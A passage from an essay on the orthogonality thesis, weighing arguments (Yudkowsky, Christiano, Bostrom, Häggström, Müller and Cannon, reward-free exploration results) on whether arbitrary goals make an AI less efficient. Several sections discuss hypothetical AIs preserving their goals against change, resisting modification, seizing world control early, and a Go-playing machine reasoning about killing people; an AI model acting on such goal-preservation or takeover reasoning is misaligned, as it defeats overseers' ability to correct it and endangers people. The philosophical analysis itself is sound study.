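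Yudkowsky also draws on the history of chess programs, the best of which look far ahead and judge every move by its effect on the result. A programmer could instead build a program from competing parts that bid for the right to move, with one part always trying to protect the queen and another always trying to control the centre. Each part would have a simpler job than finding the move most likely to win, but the program could miss wins that require giving up the queen. Pursuing a useful thing for its own sake can therefore save an agent some computation but make it worse at getting what it needs.

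He considers a harder case, in which an agent promotes a rich and worthwhile future for sentient beings. It might constantly need to check that none of its own computations are sentient. Even if this took 5% more computing, he argues, the agent could accept the extra 5%. It wouldn't build helpers that needed less computing but hoarded resources and never gave them back, because they would be worse than useless to it.

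This argument is convincing about what the agent would choose to build, but it doesn't cover the case where someone else has already built the hoarders. It also leaves open whether the 5% counts against the strong thesis. A person whom aliens paid to promote the same future would have to make the same checks, so the checks seem to be part of how tractable the goal is. If so, the absolute reading is unaffected, but the comparative reading is harder to defend, because the hoarder's goal would then suit an efficient mind slightly better.

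### Where a goal might slow an agent down

The chain of subgoals works efficiently only if the agent's parts do the jobs it gives them. In Christiano's example, internal processes instead multiply at the agent's expense. For instance, the part that handles railways might gradually become good at getting more computing power for itself instead of at laying rails. An agent that wanted only to spread might spend less effort preventing this, but nobody knows how much less.

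Christiano also suggests that useful learning methods may depend on sensory signals. A program that learns to play a video game can improve by watching the score, which it receives directly as data. If the goal is to make paperclips in the outside world, the signal "I see a paperclip" can be wrong. Christiano thinks that adapting a signal-based method to a goal about the world might take a constant fraction of an agent's resources. If that fraction were 3%, a paperclip maximizer of any size, even that of a planet, would lose 3% compared with an agent that cared only about its own signals.

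Yudkowsky tried to restate this worry in the comments. He suggested that Christiano might think superintelligences could pursue only something like internal reward, or that no efficient agent with a single goal could grow very large or improve itself. Christiano replied that both roughly described what he had in mind, and that they didn't seem meaningfully distinct given present knowledge. According to Arbital, this wasn't his leading hypothesis, but he thought it deserved significant probability.

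His remaining example, about an agent that gives only a tiny share of its storage to its goal, concerns the chain of subgoals. Yudkowsky assumes much of an agent's work can be generic, so it lays rails the same way whatever it will use the titanium for. Christiano suspects this may stop being true above some scale, which would give agents with complicated goals slightly more work.

Ordinary industry lends Yudkowsky some support. A steel mill can supply makers of cars, bridges or paperclips, and its engineers don't need to know which. Whole sciences are useful for almost any purpose. But the strong thesis requires this independence of means from ends to hold for arbitrarily large computations, and experience with steel mills can't establish that. Christiano relies less on his particular examples than on the general point that "we really don't know what's going on here".

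All of Christiano's examples favour goals that few people would want a powerful machine to have, such as spreading, controlling its own signals or pursuing something very simple. Human values are complicated and concern the outside world, so an agent that served them would do badly in every case. A paperclip maximizer would have some of the same disadvantages, but its goal would be simpler. This is why Christiano thinks that most of the plausible ways the thesis could fail would be bad news.

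### Dropping parts of a goal

A complicated goal can also take up storage and processing time. Bostrom points out that an agent may then have a reason to simplify it. If part of the utility function uses a lot of these resources and is unlikely ever to make a difference, the agent may do better by its own standards if it deletes that part.

An agent should weigh the computing power a clause uses against the probability that the clause will matter, multiplied by how much it would then matter. Suppose a paperclip maximizer's definition includes a long clause about paperclips near black holes. Keeping the clause uses computing power that could otherwise produce 100 more paperclips. The clause has a one-in-a-million chance of ever affecting a decision, and if it does, it will save ten million paperclips. The expected benefit is only ten paperclips, so the agent should delete the clause. If a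 billion paperclips were at stake, the expected benefit would be 1,000, and the agent should keep it.

An agent never has to spend more computation on a clause of its goal than the clause is worth to it, which limits how much efficiency it can lose by serving a complicated goal. But when it leaves a clause out, it gives up a little of the goal. A machine that served human values would have more reason to do this than one with a short goal, because human values probably include many considerations that matter only in rare circumstances. It would leave out a consideration only when it expected to lose very little by its present values, although it could be wrong about which circumstances would arise.

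Any agent needs some memory to store its goal, and the strong thesis allows for this. The agent would need extra memory beyond that if it had to keep many copies of the goal throughout its mind to keep its large parts working towards it, as in Christiano's example.

### What a 5% handicap would do

Christiano found Yudkowsky's test of 95% efficiency too loose. He thought 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high even if the test allowed 50% efficiency, though at that level he would call the thesis "very likely". Yudkowsky then asked whether a machine that served human values at 95% efficiency would really be at a disadvantage in colonising space or in a race to dominate the world.

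Christiano answered with a simple model. Two projects compete, and the more productive one takes over the world. Luck makes their productivity vary by a factor of two, meaning that about two thirds of such projects fall between half and double the typical level. He estimated that a project with a 5% handicap would have "maybe a 48% chance" of being the more productive one.

We can check this by taking logarithms, because he assumes that the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve. A 5% handicap lowers the average logarithm by about 0.051. Each project's logarithm has a standard deviation of ln 2, or about 0.693. The difference between two independent projects has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 0.980. So

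chance of winning = Φ(ln 0.95 / (√2 × ln 2)) ≈ Φ(−0.052) ≈ 47.9%

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. His estimate was right. If only one of the projects varied, the answer would be about 47%.

The same calculation gives an agent with 50% efficiency about a 24% chance, and one with 10% efficiency a chance of just under 1%. So luck can easily outweigh a small handicap, but not a large one. Christiano worried more that people might sloppily argue that one approach to AI was 10% as effective as another when it was really 0.0001% as effective. He preferred to aim for full efficiency to guard against such mistakes.

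He noted that a handicap matters more when luck varies less, when there are more competitors, or when the contest lasts long enough for luck to average out. If the projects competed over 100 rounds, with fresh luck in each and gains that multiplied from one round to the next, the handicapped project would win about 30% of the time. Over 1,000 rounds, it would win about 5% of the time.

After combining the model with his other views, Christiano put the loss at perhaps tenths of a per cent, which he called regrettable but far from catastrophic. He also expected that even a little coordination between countries or developers could avoid it. That is reasonable for a single race with a definite end, but less comforting if competition never stops.

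### Selection for resource-seekers

*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an online post, argues that competition will eventually remove goals such as making paperclips. An AI that didn't have to make useless paperclips would gradually get better at existing than those that did, and displace them. The post compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. A skilful person might keep the pencil upright for a long time, but some small disturbance will eventually knock it over, and it won't stand up again by itself.

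The burden here is mainly on materials and energy, because metal that becomes paperclips can't become factories or weapons. A clever paperclip maximizer could put off making paperclips until it had beaten its rivals, so the burden might be small if the contest ended. If the contest never ended, the maximizer would have to either fall behind or never make any paperclips. This is a serious problem, but someone who delivered paperclips only because aliens paid for them would have it too, so it doesn't show that wanting paperclips makes an agent think less efficiently.

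Joe Carlsmith asked a similar question about good values in a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, focusing on ways such values might be inherently disadvantaged. His example of a rival is a "locust-like" value system whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An agent that wants to leave some planets unspoiled will grow more slowly than one that doesn't, however well it thinks.

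*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* goes further and claims that a "dumb goal" also has a compute penalty. A paperclip maximizer would have to learn enough science and strategy to beat its rivals. It would also need to keep a stable idea of paperclips as its theories of physics changed, and keep treating them as its final goal after learning that it had this goal by accident. It would have to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against competitors that pursued power more directly. The post accepts that such an agent might manage all this, but argues that doing so takes resources that a power-seeker could use elsewhere.

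Some of these tasks aren't specific to paperclips. Any ambitious agent has to learn physics and watch its rivals. An agent that wanted to become more intelligent would also need a stable idea of what counted as intelligence, since it would have to choose between ways of improving itself. Maintaining the concept of a paperclip, and keeping paperclips as a final goal, might be more of a burden. But the post doesn't estimate the size of that burden, and an agent could spend a tiny share of its computing power on it and still satisfy Yudkowsky's 95% test.

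The post answers the argument from subgoals. It agrees that a paperclip maximizer can do science and gather computing power without wanting them for their own sake, but says this doesn't show whether the agent's motives will last through unexpected changes. This is a good point about survival, and Yudkowsky's chain doesn't address it because the chain describes one agent planning at one time.

It is also unclear whether competition favours great intelligence. A commenter on the post gave the example of ants, which are very successful because they are well suited to their surroundings. Software that could copy itself using few resources might do well by being fast, numerous and varied, without being very clever. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the universe, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. Intelligence also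 takes resources to maintain, so an agent may be better off without some of it. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

A paperclip maximizer could also escape the pressure by winning early. If one machine gained control of everything before competition had removed its goal, being 5% less efficient would no longer put it at a disadvantage, because it would have no rivals. According to the post, this is the strongest objection, but the winner would still have to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its own descendants, all of which take a lot of thought. That thought would serve its goal, however, and the need for it doesn't imply that the goal would change. The pressure might continue inside the machine, as in Christiano's example of parts that multiply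 at the expense of the whole. The machine could respond by comparing copies of itself and restoring an earlier version when it found errors, but it is unknown how well this would work over very long periods.

The post's author says he would change his mind if agents with narrow, rigid goals routinely beat agents that pursued intelligence in complex environments. Such a contest would be good evidence about which goals survive. To learn whether the narrow goal made an agent think less efficiently, an experimenter would also have to ensure that both agents devoted equal resources to things other than competing.

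### Planning afresh and learned habits

Most of these arguments treat an agent as a planner that works out what to do from its goal. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, points out in *Orthogonality is expensive* that many machine-learning systems don't work this way. His argument is about whether we can give a running AI a new goal, which he distinguishes from whether we can design an AI for any goal.

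A machine could serve an arbitrary goal if its designers kept its world model, planner and reward function separate. The planner uses the model to predict what each action would lead to, and the reward function ranks the results. Someone could then give the machine a different goal by replacing only the reward function. But full planning at every step takes a huge amount of computing.

Many systems that learn by trial and error avoid planning afresh for each decision by learning directly which action tends to work well in each situation, much like forming a habit. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge explains that collecting solved examples and learning from them takes more computing at first, but each new answer then takes very little. Suppose planning takes 1,000 units of computing per decision, while a habit takes a million units to learn and one unit per use. After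 about a thousand decisions, the habit will have used less computing in total.

Saving computation this way makes an agent less flexible. Habits that work well for one reward may work very badly for another. A system trained for a single reward may also learn nothing about parts of the world that don't affect that reward, so it can't easily plan for a new goal. If someone replaced a warehouse robot's reward function with one for playing chess, the robot would still know only how to move boxes. Millidge concludes that complete flexibility is one extreme of a trade-off, and that we shouldn't expect real systems to have it.

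This is a good reason to doubt that a powerful AI will be easy to redirect, but a weak objection to the strong thesis, which requires one good design for each goal and allows the designs to differ. One commenter said he had always seen the ability to design an AI for any goal as the core of the thesis. A commenter on a summary of *Orthogonality is expensive* argued similarly that a factory control system built to be clever from the start could be dangerous even if nobody could combine an existing control system with an existing clever AI.

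But habits complicate the argument about program length, which used a general planner, M, that accepts any goal as input. M might be short, but an agent that used it for every decision would be slow, while a fast agent with habits for one goal might need a very long program. If a designer had to choose between a long program and a slow one, that would be awkward for the strong thesis, which denies that a goal need make an agent longer or slower.

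An agent can avoid this choice by starting with a general planner and forming its own habits. Its original program would contain only M, its goal, and a method of learning. After enough practice making paperclips, it would have fast routines for common tasks and would plan carefully only when something unusual happened. People seem to work roughly like this. A commenter on *Beren's Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* notes that people are pretty good at deliberate planning when they want to be, and cites the game-playing program MuZero as an artificial system that plans using learned parts.

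Learning habits might still be harder for some goals than for others. A paperclip maximizer can soon see whether a new machine makes more paperclips, while an agent that wants civilisation to flourish in a thousand years gets hardly any feedback. But a person paid by aliens to pursue the same goal would have to wait just as long for feedback, so the difficulty comes from how tractable the goal is. This difficulty would count against the thesis only if wanting the result for its own sake made the feedback harder to use, as Christiano's suggestion about sensory signals implies.

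### Exploring before the goal is known

An agent with a settled goal can save effort by not learning things irrelevant to that goal. Researchers have calculated how much effort this saves in one simple setting. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that must explore its world before it learns what its goal is.

The world has S possible states, and the agent can choose among A actions in each. Each action leads to possible next states with probabilities the agent doesn't know at first. After H steps, the episode ends and the agent starts again. During the exploration phase, it acts without receiving any reward. It then gets a reward function, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each action in each state at each step. Without exploring further, it must find a policy whose expected total reward is within a small amount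 ε of the best possible.

The algorithm of Jin and colleagues works as follows:

1. For each state and each step, it invents a reward that the agent gets only by reaching that state at that step, and learns policies that are good at reaching it.
2. It picks repeatedly at random from all these policies and records what happens when the agent follows them.
3. It estimates the probability of each result by counting how often it occurred.
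4. When it receives the real reward function, it uses these estimates to find a good policy.

Some states are almost impossible to reach, so the agent can't collect much data about them. But if even the best policy reaches a state only once in a million episodes, a mistake about what happens there will hardly affect the expected reward.

Jin and colleagues prove that this exploration is enough for any number of reward functions, even if an adversary chooses them. Leaving out constants, logarithms and less important terms, the number of episodes is

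- one reward function, known in advance: S × A × H² / ε²
- any reward function, unknown in advance: at least S² × A × H² / ε², and at most S² × A × H⁵ / ε².

Not knowing the goal therefore multiplies the exploration needed by a factor of about S, the number of states. In a world with 1,000 states, an agent would need roughly a thousand times as much exploration, though the constants could change the exact ratio.

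A simple example shows where the extra factor comes from. Suppose an action takes the agent to one of 1,000 rooms at random. If the agent knows the reward in each room, it needs to learn only the action's average reward, a single number. If the rewards could be anything, it has to know roughly the probability of reaching each room, because any large error in those probabilities would make its estimate of the average reward badly wrong for some set of rewards. The proof of the lower bound uses many such choices, with nearly equal probabilities that are hard to tell apart.

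None of these formulas depends on what the goal is. The algorithm represents a reward for making paperclips and a reward for healing the sick in the same way, as lists of numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that knows its goal from the start has the same guarantee in either case. No goal needs more exploration than the guarantee allows, and some need less, such as one that gives the same reward for every action. Keeping the goal open requires more exploration, which fits Millidge's claim that flexibility takes more resources. This also suggests that general curiosity can be wasteful, because an agent that explores everything for its own sake may collect far more information than a paperclip maximizer would need.

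The extra factor of S applies when the agent keeps a separate entry for every state and has to be ready for every possible reward, so it isn't a general law. Jin and colleagues left open whether an agent could explore in fewer episodes if the reward were fixed in advance but hidden, or if there were only a few possible rewards. Later papers extended their framework to worlds with too many states for separate entries, including *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) and *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2021). *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that the gap in d disappears in "linear" worlds, where a list of d features captures how the world responds to actions. Exploration for any reward takes at most about d² × H⁵ / ε² episodes, and even a single known reward needs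 at least about d² × H² / ε². Apart from the difference in H, an agent in such a world can learn enough to serve any goal in about as many episodes as it needs for one.

These theorems count episodes of experience, not computing time. They also assume that the agent can start again after every mistake, that no rivals try to stop it, and that its goal is a list of rewards it can look up. A real paperclip maximizer would have no such list and would have to infer from its observations whether it had made a paperclip.

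## Reflection: could an agent see that its goal is worthless and keep it?

An agent might have a short program, plan quickly and still run into trouble when it thinks about whether its goal is worth pursuing. People sometimes give up a hobby or a career after asking themselves what the point of it is. Many people expect a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer to give up paperclips in the same way. If it never did, they suspect, something would have to be stopping it, and this would make it less intelligent than it could be. The argument goes like this:

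1. A highly intelligent agent can examine its final goals as well as its plans.
2. If it examined the goal of making paperclips carefully enough, it would see that paperclips don't matter.
3. If it saw this, it would stop wanting to make them.
4. So an agent that goes on making paperclips has a blind spot. Either it can't examine its goal or it gets the answer wrong.
5. Such a blind spot would also make the agent worse at other kinds of thinking.

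If all of this is right, the strong thesis is false, because anyone who wanted an agent that keeps maximizing paperclips would have to accept a less capable one.

The objection depends on the claim that the blind spot makes the agent worse at other things. An agent whose goal deserves every criticism philosophers could make of it might still invent new technology and outwit its opponents. The strong thesis is about how well an agent can think and act, so to refute it, a critic has to show that the agent is less capable, not just that it is at fault.

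### Can a machine reflect on its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that warnings about AI rely on two senses of "intelligence". The claim that a superintelligent machine could escape human control is about general intelligence, the kind people have, only more of it. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. They accept both claims on these readings, but they think a machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to reject that goal, so a machine far cleverer than any person should be able to do the same.

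Müller and Cannon consider four ways to resist this conclusion: intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, might be able to but not do it, might reflect but never revise their goals as a result, or might revise them but fail to act on the new ones. They answer that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that some intelligent agents do so, but the strong thesis requires only that an equally intelligent agent could be built differently, and facts about people can't rule that out.

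*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) replies to each of the four suggestions. Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do any kind of thinking that people can. He also agrees that it would act on whatever goal it ended up with, because a machine's goal just is what it acts towards. He is unsure how often it would think about its final goal. People seem to think about their final goals more than other animals do, so cleverer machines might do it even more, but how often they do it may depend on their design.

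His main reply is that reflection would rarely lead the machine to change its goal. Suppose it wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips. It needs a standard to compare them, and its standard is the number of paperclips. It therefore asks having which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer is nearly always its current one.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't rise above this narrow standard. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a true paperclip maximizer. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some deeper measure. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal, which the objection denies.

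A defender also needs to explain why people revise their goals if a superintelligence wouldn't. Bostrom and Häggström both suggest that people often don't know exactly what their final goals are. A lawyer who quits may have wanted respect or security all along and found that the law was a poor way to get it. Dung suggests we could compare a machine's final goal to the human drives for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up after thinking about them. The comparison is imperfect because some people starve themselves for a cause, although they still get hungry.

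A paperclip maximizer could therefore examine its goal as thoroughly as anyone. It could read all of moral philosophy and write an excellent essay on why paperclips are worthless. This leaves open whether anything it learned would give it a reason to stop making them.

### Is there anything for it to discover?

If "paperclips don't matter" means only that people don't care about them, the machine will already know this and have no reason to change. The blind-spot argument seems to require moral realism, the view that moral truths exist regardless of what anyone thinks.

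Müller and Cannon describe a superintelligent machine that wants to win at Go. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone might improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that killing everyone has negative utility, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. It seems arbitrary to assume that the machine would have the first three thoughts but not the last two.

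Häggström replies that the machine could consider all of these thoughts but wouldn't necessarily accept them. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing everyone doesn't have negative utility when the number of wins stays the same, and a clever machine would notice this. If it means breaking the Ten Commandments, or reducing total pleasure minus suffering, the machine could agree that killing everyone would have negative utility and still not care.

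This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but a moral realist will say it overlooks the fact that some outcomes are worse whatever anyone's goal is. The realist can add that a machine able to take over the world would have to know calculus, and would know that no bachelors are married. Nobody learns these things by observation. If the machine can discover truths of this kind, it would be odd if its reasoning failed only in ethics.

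But false beliefs about value differ from false beliefs about mathematics. A false belief about calculus contradicts other things the machine believes, so careful reasoning will expose it, while the belief that only paperclips matter doesn't seem to contradict anything. If reasoning works mainly by making beliefs more consistent, a machine that begins with strange values may end up with strange values that are perfectly consistent. Someone who thinks reasoning can also grasp new moral truths directly won't accept this. So even people who agree that there are moral truths can disagree about whether intelligence is enough to find them.

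### From knowing what is right to wanting it

Even if the machine finds out that making paperclips is worthless, the blind-spot argument also requires this knowledge to change what the machine wants. Arbital calls the view that the knowledge must have this effect "universalist moral internalism". The term distinguishes this view from the more common internalism about what speakers mean by "right", which a paperclip maximizer doesn't contradict.

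Häggström says a superintelligence would become moral in this way only if there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and knowing it compels the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and admits that if it is true, most of his reply to Müller and Cannon fails. He is sceptical of it but thinks it deserves some probability.

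Philosophers disagree about parts of the blind-spot argument. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% favoured internalism and 45% its opposite, externalism. If views on realism and internalism were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower. Many internalists also hold weaker versions of the view than the argument requires.

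In one weaker version, a moral judgement motivates anyone who is psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. In another version, competing desires can outweigh this motivation. That would be a small problem for the strong thesis, because a superintelligence might always feel some pull towards mercy, even if a much stronger desire for paperclips always won. It could behave almost exactly like a paperclip maximizer, but paperclips couldn't be the only thing it wanted.

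Dung argues that even if strong internalism is true, a superintelligence need not be moral. He imagines an amoralist, such as a professor of ethics who gives other people excellent moral advice but feels no desire to follow it herself. Most strong internalists accept that such people could exist, but say that the professor isn't making real moral judgements, because she uses the word "ought" without its full meaning. Describing her this way doesn't give her any new motives. If a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, these philosophers would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

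The machine would lack the motive that a sincere moral judgement requires, which one could call a blind spot. It could still predict every moral argument that people would make, and nothing in the internalist's view suggests that it would be worse at physics or strategy.

Bostrom allows that some beliefs might motivate an agent all by themselves. He gives three ways in which his thesis could be true anyway:

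- The agent might have other desires strong enough to override the motive.
- It might be extremely intelligent without having those particular beliefs.
- Its mind might be so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires, and its makers could still get it to pursue any goal.

These are good defences of the possibility thesis, but they don't fully protect the strong thesis. An agent that constantly had to override a moral motive might waste effort doing so. An agent that lacked the beliefs might also lack a faculty that was useful for other things. And an alien mind might be possible but very inefficient.

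Arbital lists a universalist moral internalist's possible responses to a paperclip maximizer that builds Dyson spheres, huge structures that surround stars and collect their energy. He could claim that the machine isn't really intelligent or doesn't really understand morality, but this changes how we describe the machine, not what it can do. He could conclude that nothing is right or wrong, since no moral argument can persuade the machine. But the machine doesn't care whether its goal would persuade everyone, so it is unclear why people should demand this of morality. He could also claim that the machine's mind must be damaged in a way that makes it less capable, which is the only one of these responses that threatens the strong thesis.

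Dung discusses evidence for this claim from the philosopher Peter Railton, who points out that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. Railton suggests that the abilities to respond well to evidence and to moral considerations may have a common root. If so, one might be unable to remove an agent's moral sensitivity "without serious impairment" of its general intelligence. Dung notes that this is compatible with the possibility thesis. It would conflict with the strong thesis, though, because a paperclip maximizer would need an impairment that a benevolent machine wouldn't, and that would be an extra difficulty.

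The evidence about psychopaths concerns human brains, though. Callousness and poor judgement might both result from the same abnormality in a person, and an engineer might be able to produce one without the other. An agent can also be sensitive to moral considerations without caring about them. A con artist, for example, has to notice that his victim is lonely or frightened, and uses this to rob her.

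### A saucer of mud

G. E. M. Anscombe raised a different doubt in *Intention* (1957). She imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. When we ask what he wants it for, he says he just wants it. He doesn't enjoy the smell, it doesn't remind him of anything, and he has no use for it. Anscombe thought that if he rejected every such suggestion, we would no longer understand what he meant by "want". In her view, to make sense of a desire we have to know what seems desirable about its object to the person who wants it, although this needn't be anything morally good.

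Warren Quinn gave a similar example in *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993). A man tends to turn on any radio that he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and he isn't trying to avoid silence. Quinn argued that this tendency gives him no reason at all to turn one on.

A paperclip maximizer resembles these men, since it needn't enjoy paperclips or find them beautiful. If Anscombe and Quinn are right, we may be wrong to say that it wants paperclips or has any reason to make them. But Quinn's man still turns on radios. If he were also a brilliant planner whose tendency governed his plans, he might build a radio factory and a machine to switch on every radio it made. We can describe this behaviour without the word "want". In the strong thesis, "goal" means what an agent's planning aims at, whether or not we can sympathise with the aim.

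A planner has to compare distant outcomes. People do this by thinking about what would be good, but a planner can also do it by scoring the outcomes under a utility function. This is a reply to one possible objection, that Quinn's man only reacts to the radios in front of him and that carrying out a plan for years takes more than a reflex.

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Christine Korsgaard argued that the rule that people should take the means to their ends can't be the only rule of practical reasoning. Suppose I want to catch a train, so I ought to leave now. If wanting to catch it is just a fact about what I am going to pursue, and I stay at home, then it seems I wasn't really pursuing it, so I haven't broken the rule. I can break the rule only if my end has some authority over me, and Korsgaard thought this required me to see a reason for the end itself.

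Other philosophers also hold that reasons to take the means to an end depend on something besides desire. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Raz treats these reasons as derivative, because we have them only when we have reasons to do something else. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* goes further and replaces the relation between means and ends with the structure of the values that a person acts for.

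These views may well be right about what people ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war. He knows that pressing a certain button is necessary and sufficient to start it. If he intends to press it, his intentions are coherent. Theories that base reasons on desires imply that he ought to intend this, while theories that base them on values presumably don't. But this disagreement doesn't affect his ability to start the war.

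The same is true of a machine. A chess program can look for winning moves without having any reason to win. Korsgaard's argument might show that a paperclip maximizer isn't fully rational, or that it isn't really following a rule when it chooses the best plan. To show that it would plan badly, we would need a further argument that searching for good plans depends on seeing the goal as worthwhile. People do tend to work less hard when they think their work is pointless, but a machine that ranked plans only by the number of paperclips they would produce would have no preference for doing anything else.

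### Parfit's Tuesdays

Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays can seem to support critics of the thesis. If his preference is irrational, we might expect a sufficiently intelligent version of him to notice that Tuesday is just a day and start caring about pain on Tuesdays. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer should then notice something similar about paperclips.

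But this misunderstands the example. Parfit's man knows all the relevant facts, including that pain on a Tuesday will hurt as much as pain on any other day, that he will be the one who feels it, and that the calendar is only a convention. Parfit used him to argue that rationality must involve more than true beliefs and consistent preferences, because the man has both and still seems irrational. The example works only if someone can reason perfectly well about the facts and still want something absurd, which is close to what a defender of the strong thesis believes.

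In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Sharon Street argues that such a man needn't be making a mistake. She thinks that an agent's reasons depend on its own values. She discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", people whose values are bizarre but fit together perfectly, and argues that once we imagine their lives in enough detail, it is no longer obvious that they have reason to change.

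Street distinguishes two ways of understanding Parfit's man. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply that proposes a further reading, describes one in which the man is indifferent only to future Tuesdays, so his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he is happy to schedule an agonising operation for the next day if this spares him a slight pain on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he bitterly regrets it. Street points out that he would be at war with himself, because on Monday he would have to prevent himself from cancelling the operation on Tuesday.

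On this reading, Parfit's man is less capable. He might spend Monday locking himself into the hospital and Tuesday trying to break out. This happens because his preferences change every week, not because they are worthless. A paperclip maximizer wants the same thing every day, so it has no such conflict. Someone who kept changing his mind about which worthy cause to support would waste effort in the same way.

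Parfit and Street disagree about whether a coherent eccentric is at fault. The strong thesis doesn't depend on which of them is right, because neither view implies that every eccentric plans poorly.

### Gandhi's pill

Even if a paperclip maximizer could calmly accept that its goal was worthless, it might lose the goal by accident or decide to replace it. Yudkowsky argues that it would have a reason to keep the goal. In his example, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does and refuses it because he doesn't want anyone to die, regardless of whether he would be satisfied with his new desires after taking it.

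A paperclip maximizer can think about its own code in the same way. Suppose it expects to make ten million paperclips if it keeps its goal, and only a thousand if it rewrites itself to promote the welfare of all sapient life. It judges both futures by the number of paperclips, so it keeps its goal. It never has to believe that paperclips are worth making in any deeper sense, so it doesn't need a blind spot to protect such a belief.

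Bostrom thinks goals in one sense matter even more to such an agent than survival. Software can copy itself and move between computers. A paperclip maximizer may not mind if someone deletes one copy, as long as something else will go on making paperclips. It would also keep changing its instrumental goals as it learned more, such as by switching from one kind of steel to another.

Arbital asks whether this argument would protect false beliefs just as well. An agent that thinks the sky is green won't want to make itself believe the sky is blue, since it expects that belief to be false. The comparison is partly right, because an agent has no reason to make arbitrary changes to its starting probabilities. But the agent knows that a camera's readings depend on the colour of the sky, so it expects to do better if it looks and then believes what it sees. It has no similar way to find out that it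 should stop wanting paperclips, because it wouldn't expect to get more paperclips by making its desire depend on the reading of some instrument.

There are exceptions, as Miller and colleagues showed with their examples from game theory. Bostrom adds that an agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Häggström imagines that a much more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximizer, reads its code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. If the machine obeys, its captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips. The machine works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it changes its goal. Häggström notes that it might refuse under functional decision theory, a controversial theory of rational choice that its supporters designed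 partly to resist blackmail.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a formal test for cases like this. A goal encourages tampering if an agent could score higher on its present goal by changing that goal. To check this, we assume that changing the goal never scores higher than keeping it, and see whether the agent's best actions change. In Häggström's example, the machine expects about zero paperclips if it keeps its goal and 10^17 if it changes it. If we cap the second number at zero, the machine no longer has any reason to obey, so the goal of making paperclips does encourage tampering in this situation.

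In all of these exceptions, the agent changes its goal because the change serves what it already wants, not because it has seen that the goal is worthless.

### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goal?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the usual conclusion from cases like Gandhi's. They distinguish means-rationality, choosing suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument relies only on means-rationality. They claim that an agent can drop its goal without violating means-rationality, because once it has dropped the goal, it no longer has to do anything to achieve it.

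A critic of the paper simplifies one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a certain button on the first day, but she doesn't press it. She paints half the wall that day, while she still wants it to be blue, and doesn't paint on the second day because she no longer does. According to the paper, she is not irrational at any time.

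The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses it. Southan and colleagues answer that abandoning the goal can't make her fail to achieve it while she still has it, because the failure comes later, when the goal is no longer hers. The critic thinks this is irrelevant, because means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to its goal, and Marian doesn't take them.

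The critic seems right about goals like Marian's. She wants the wall to be blue even if she later stops wanting it. Gandhi's objection to murder is an even clearer case, since he wouldn't accept a future full of murders just because he would no longer mind them.

In the online discussion of the paper, participants put the difference into formulas. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, V_0 the agent's present way of scoring states, and V_t the way it will score them at time t. An agent could try to maximise either of these sums:

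- present goal: V_0(s_1) + V_0(s_2) + V_0(s_3) + ...
- whatever goal it has at the time: V_1(s_1) + V_2(s_2) + V_3(s_3) + ...

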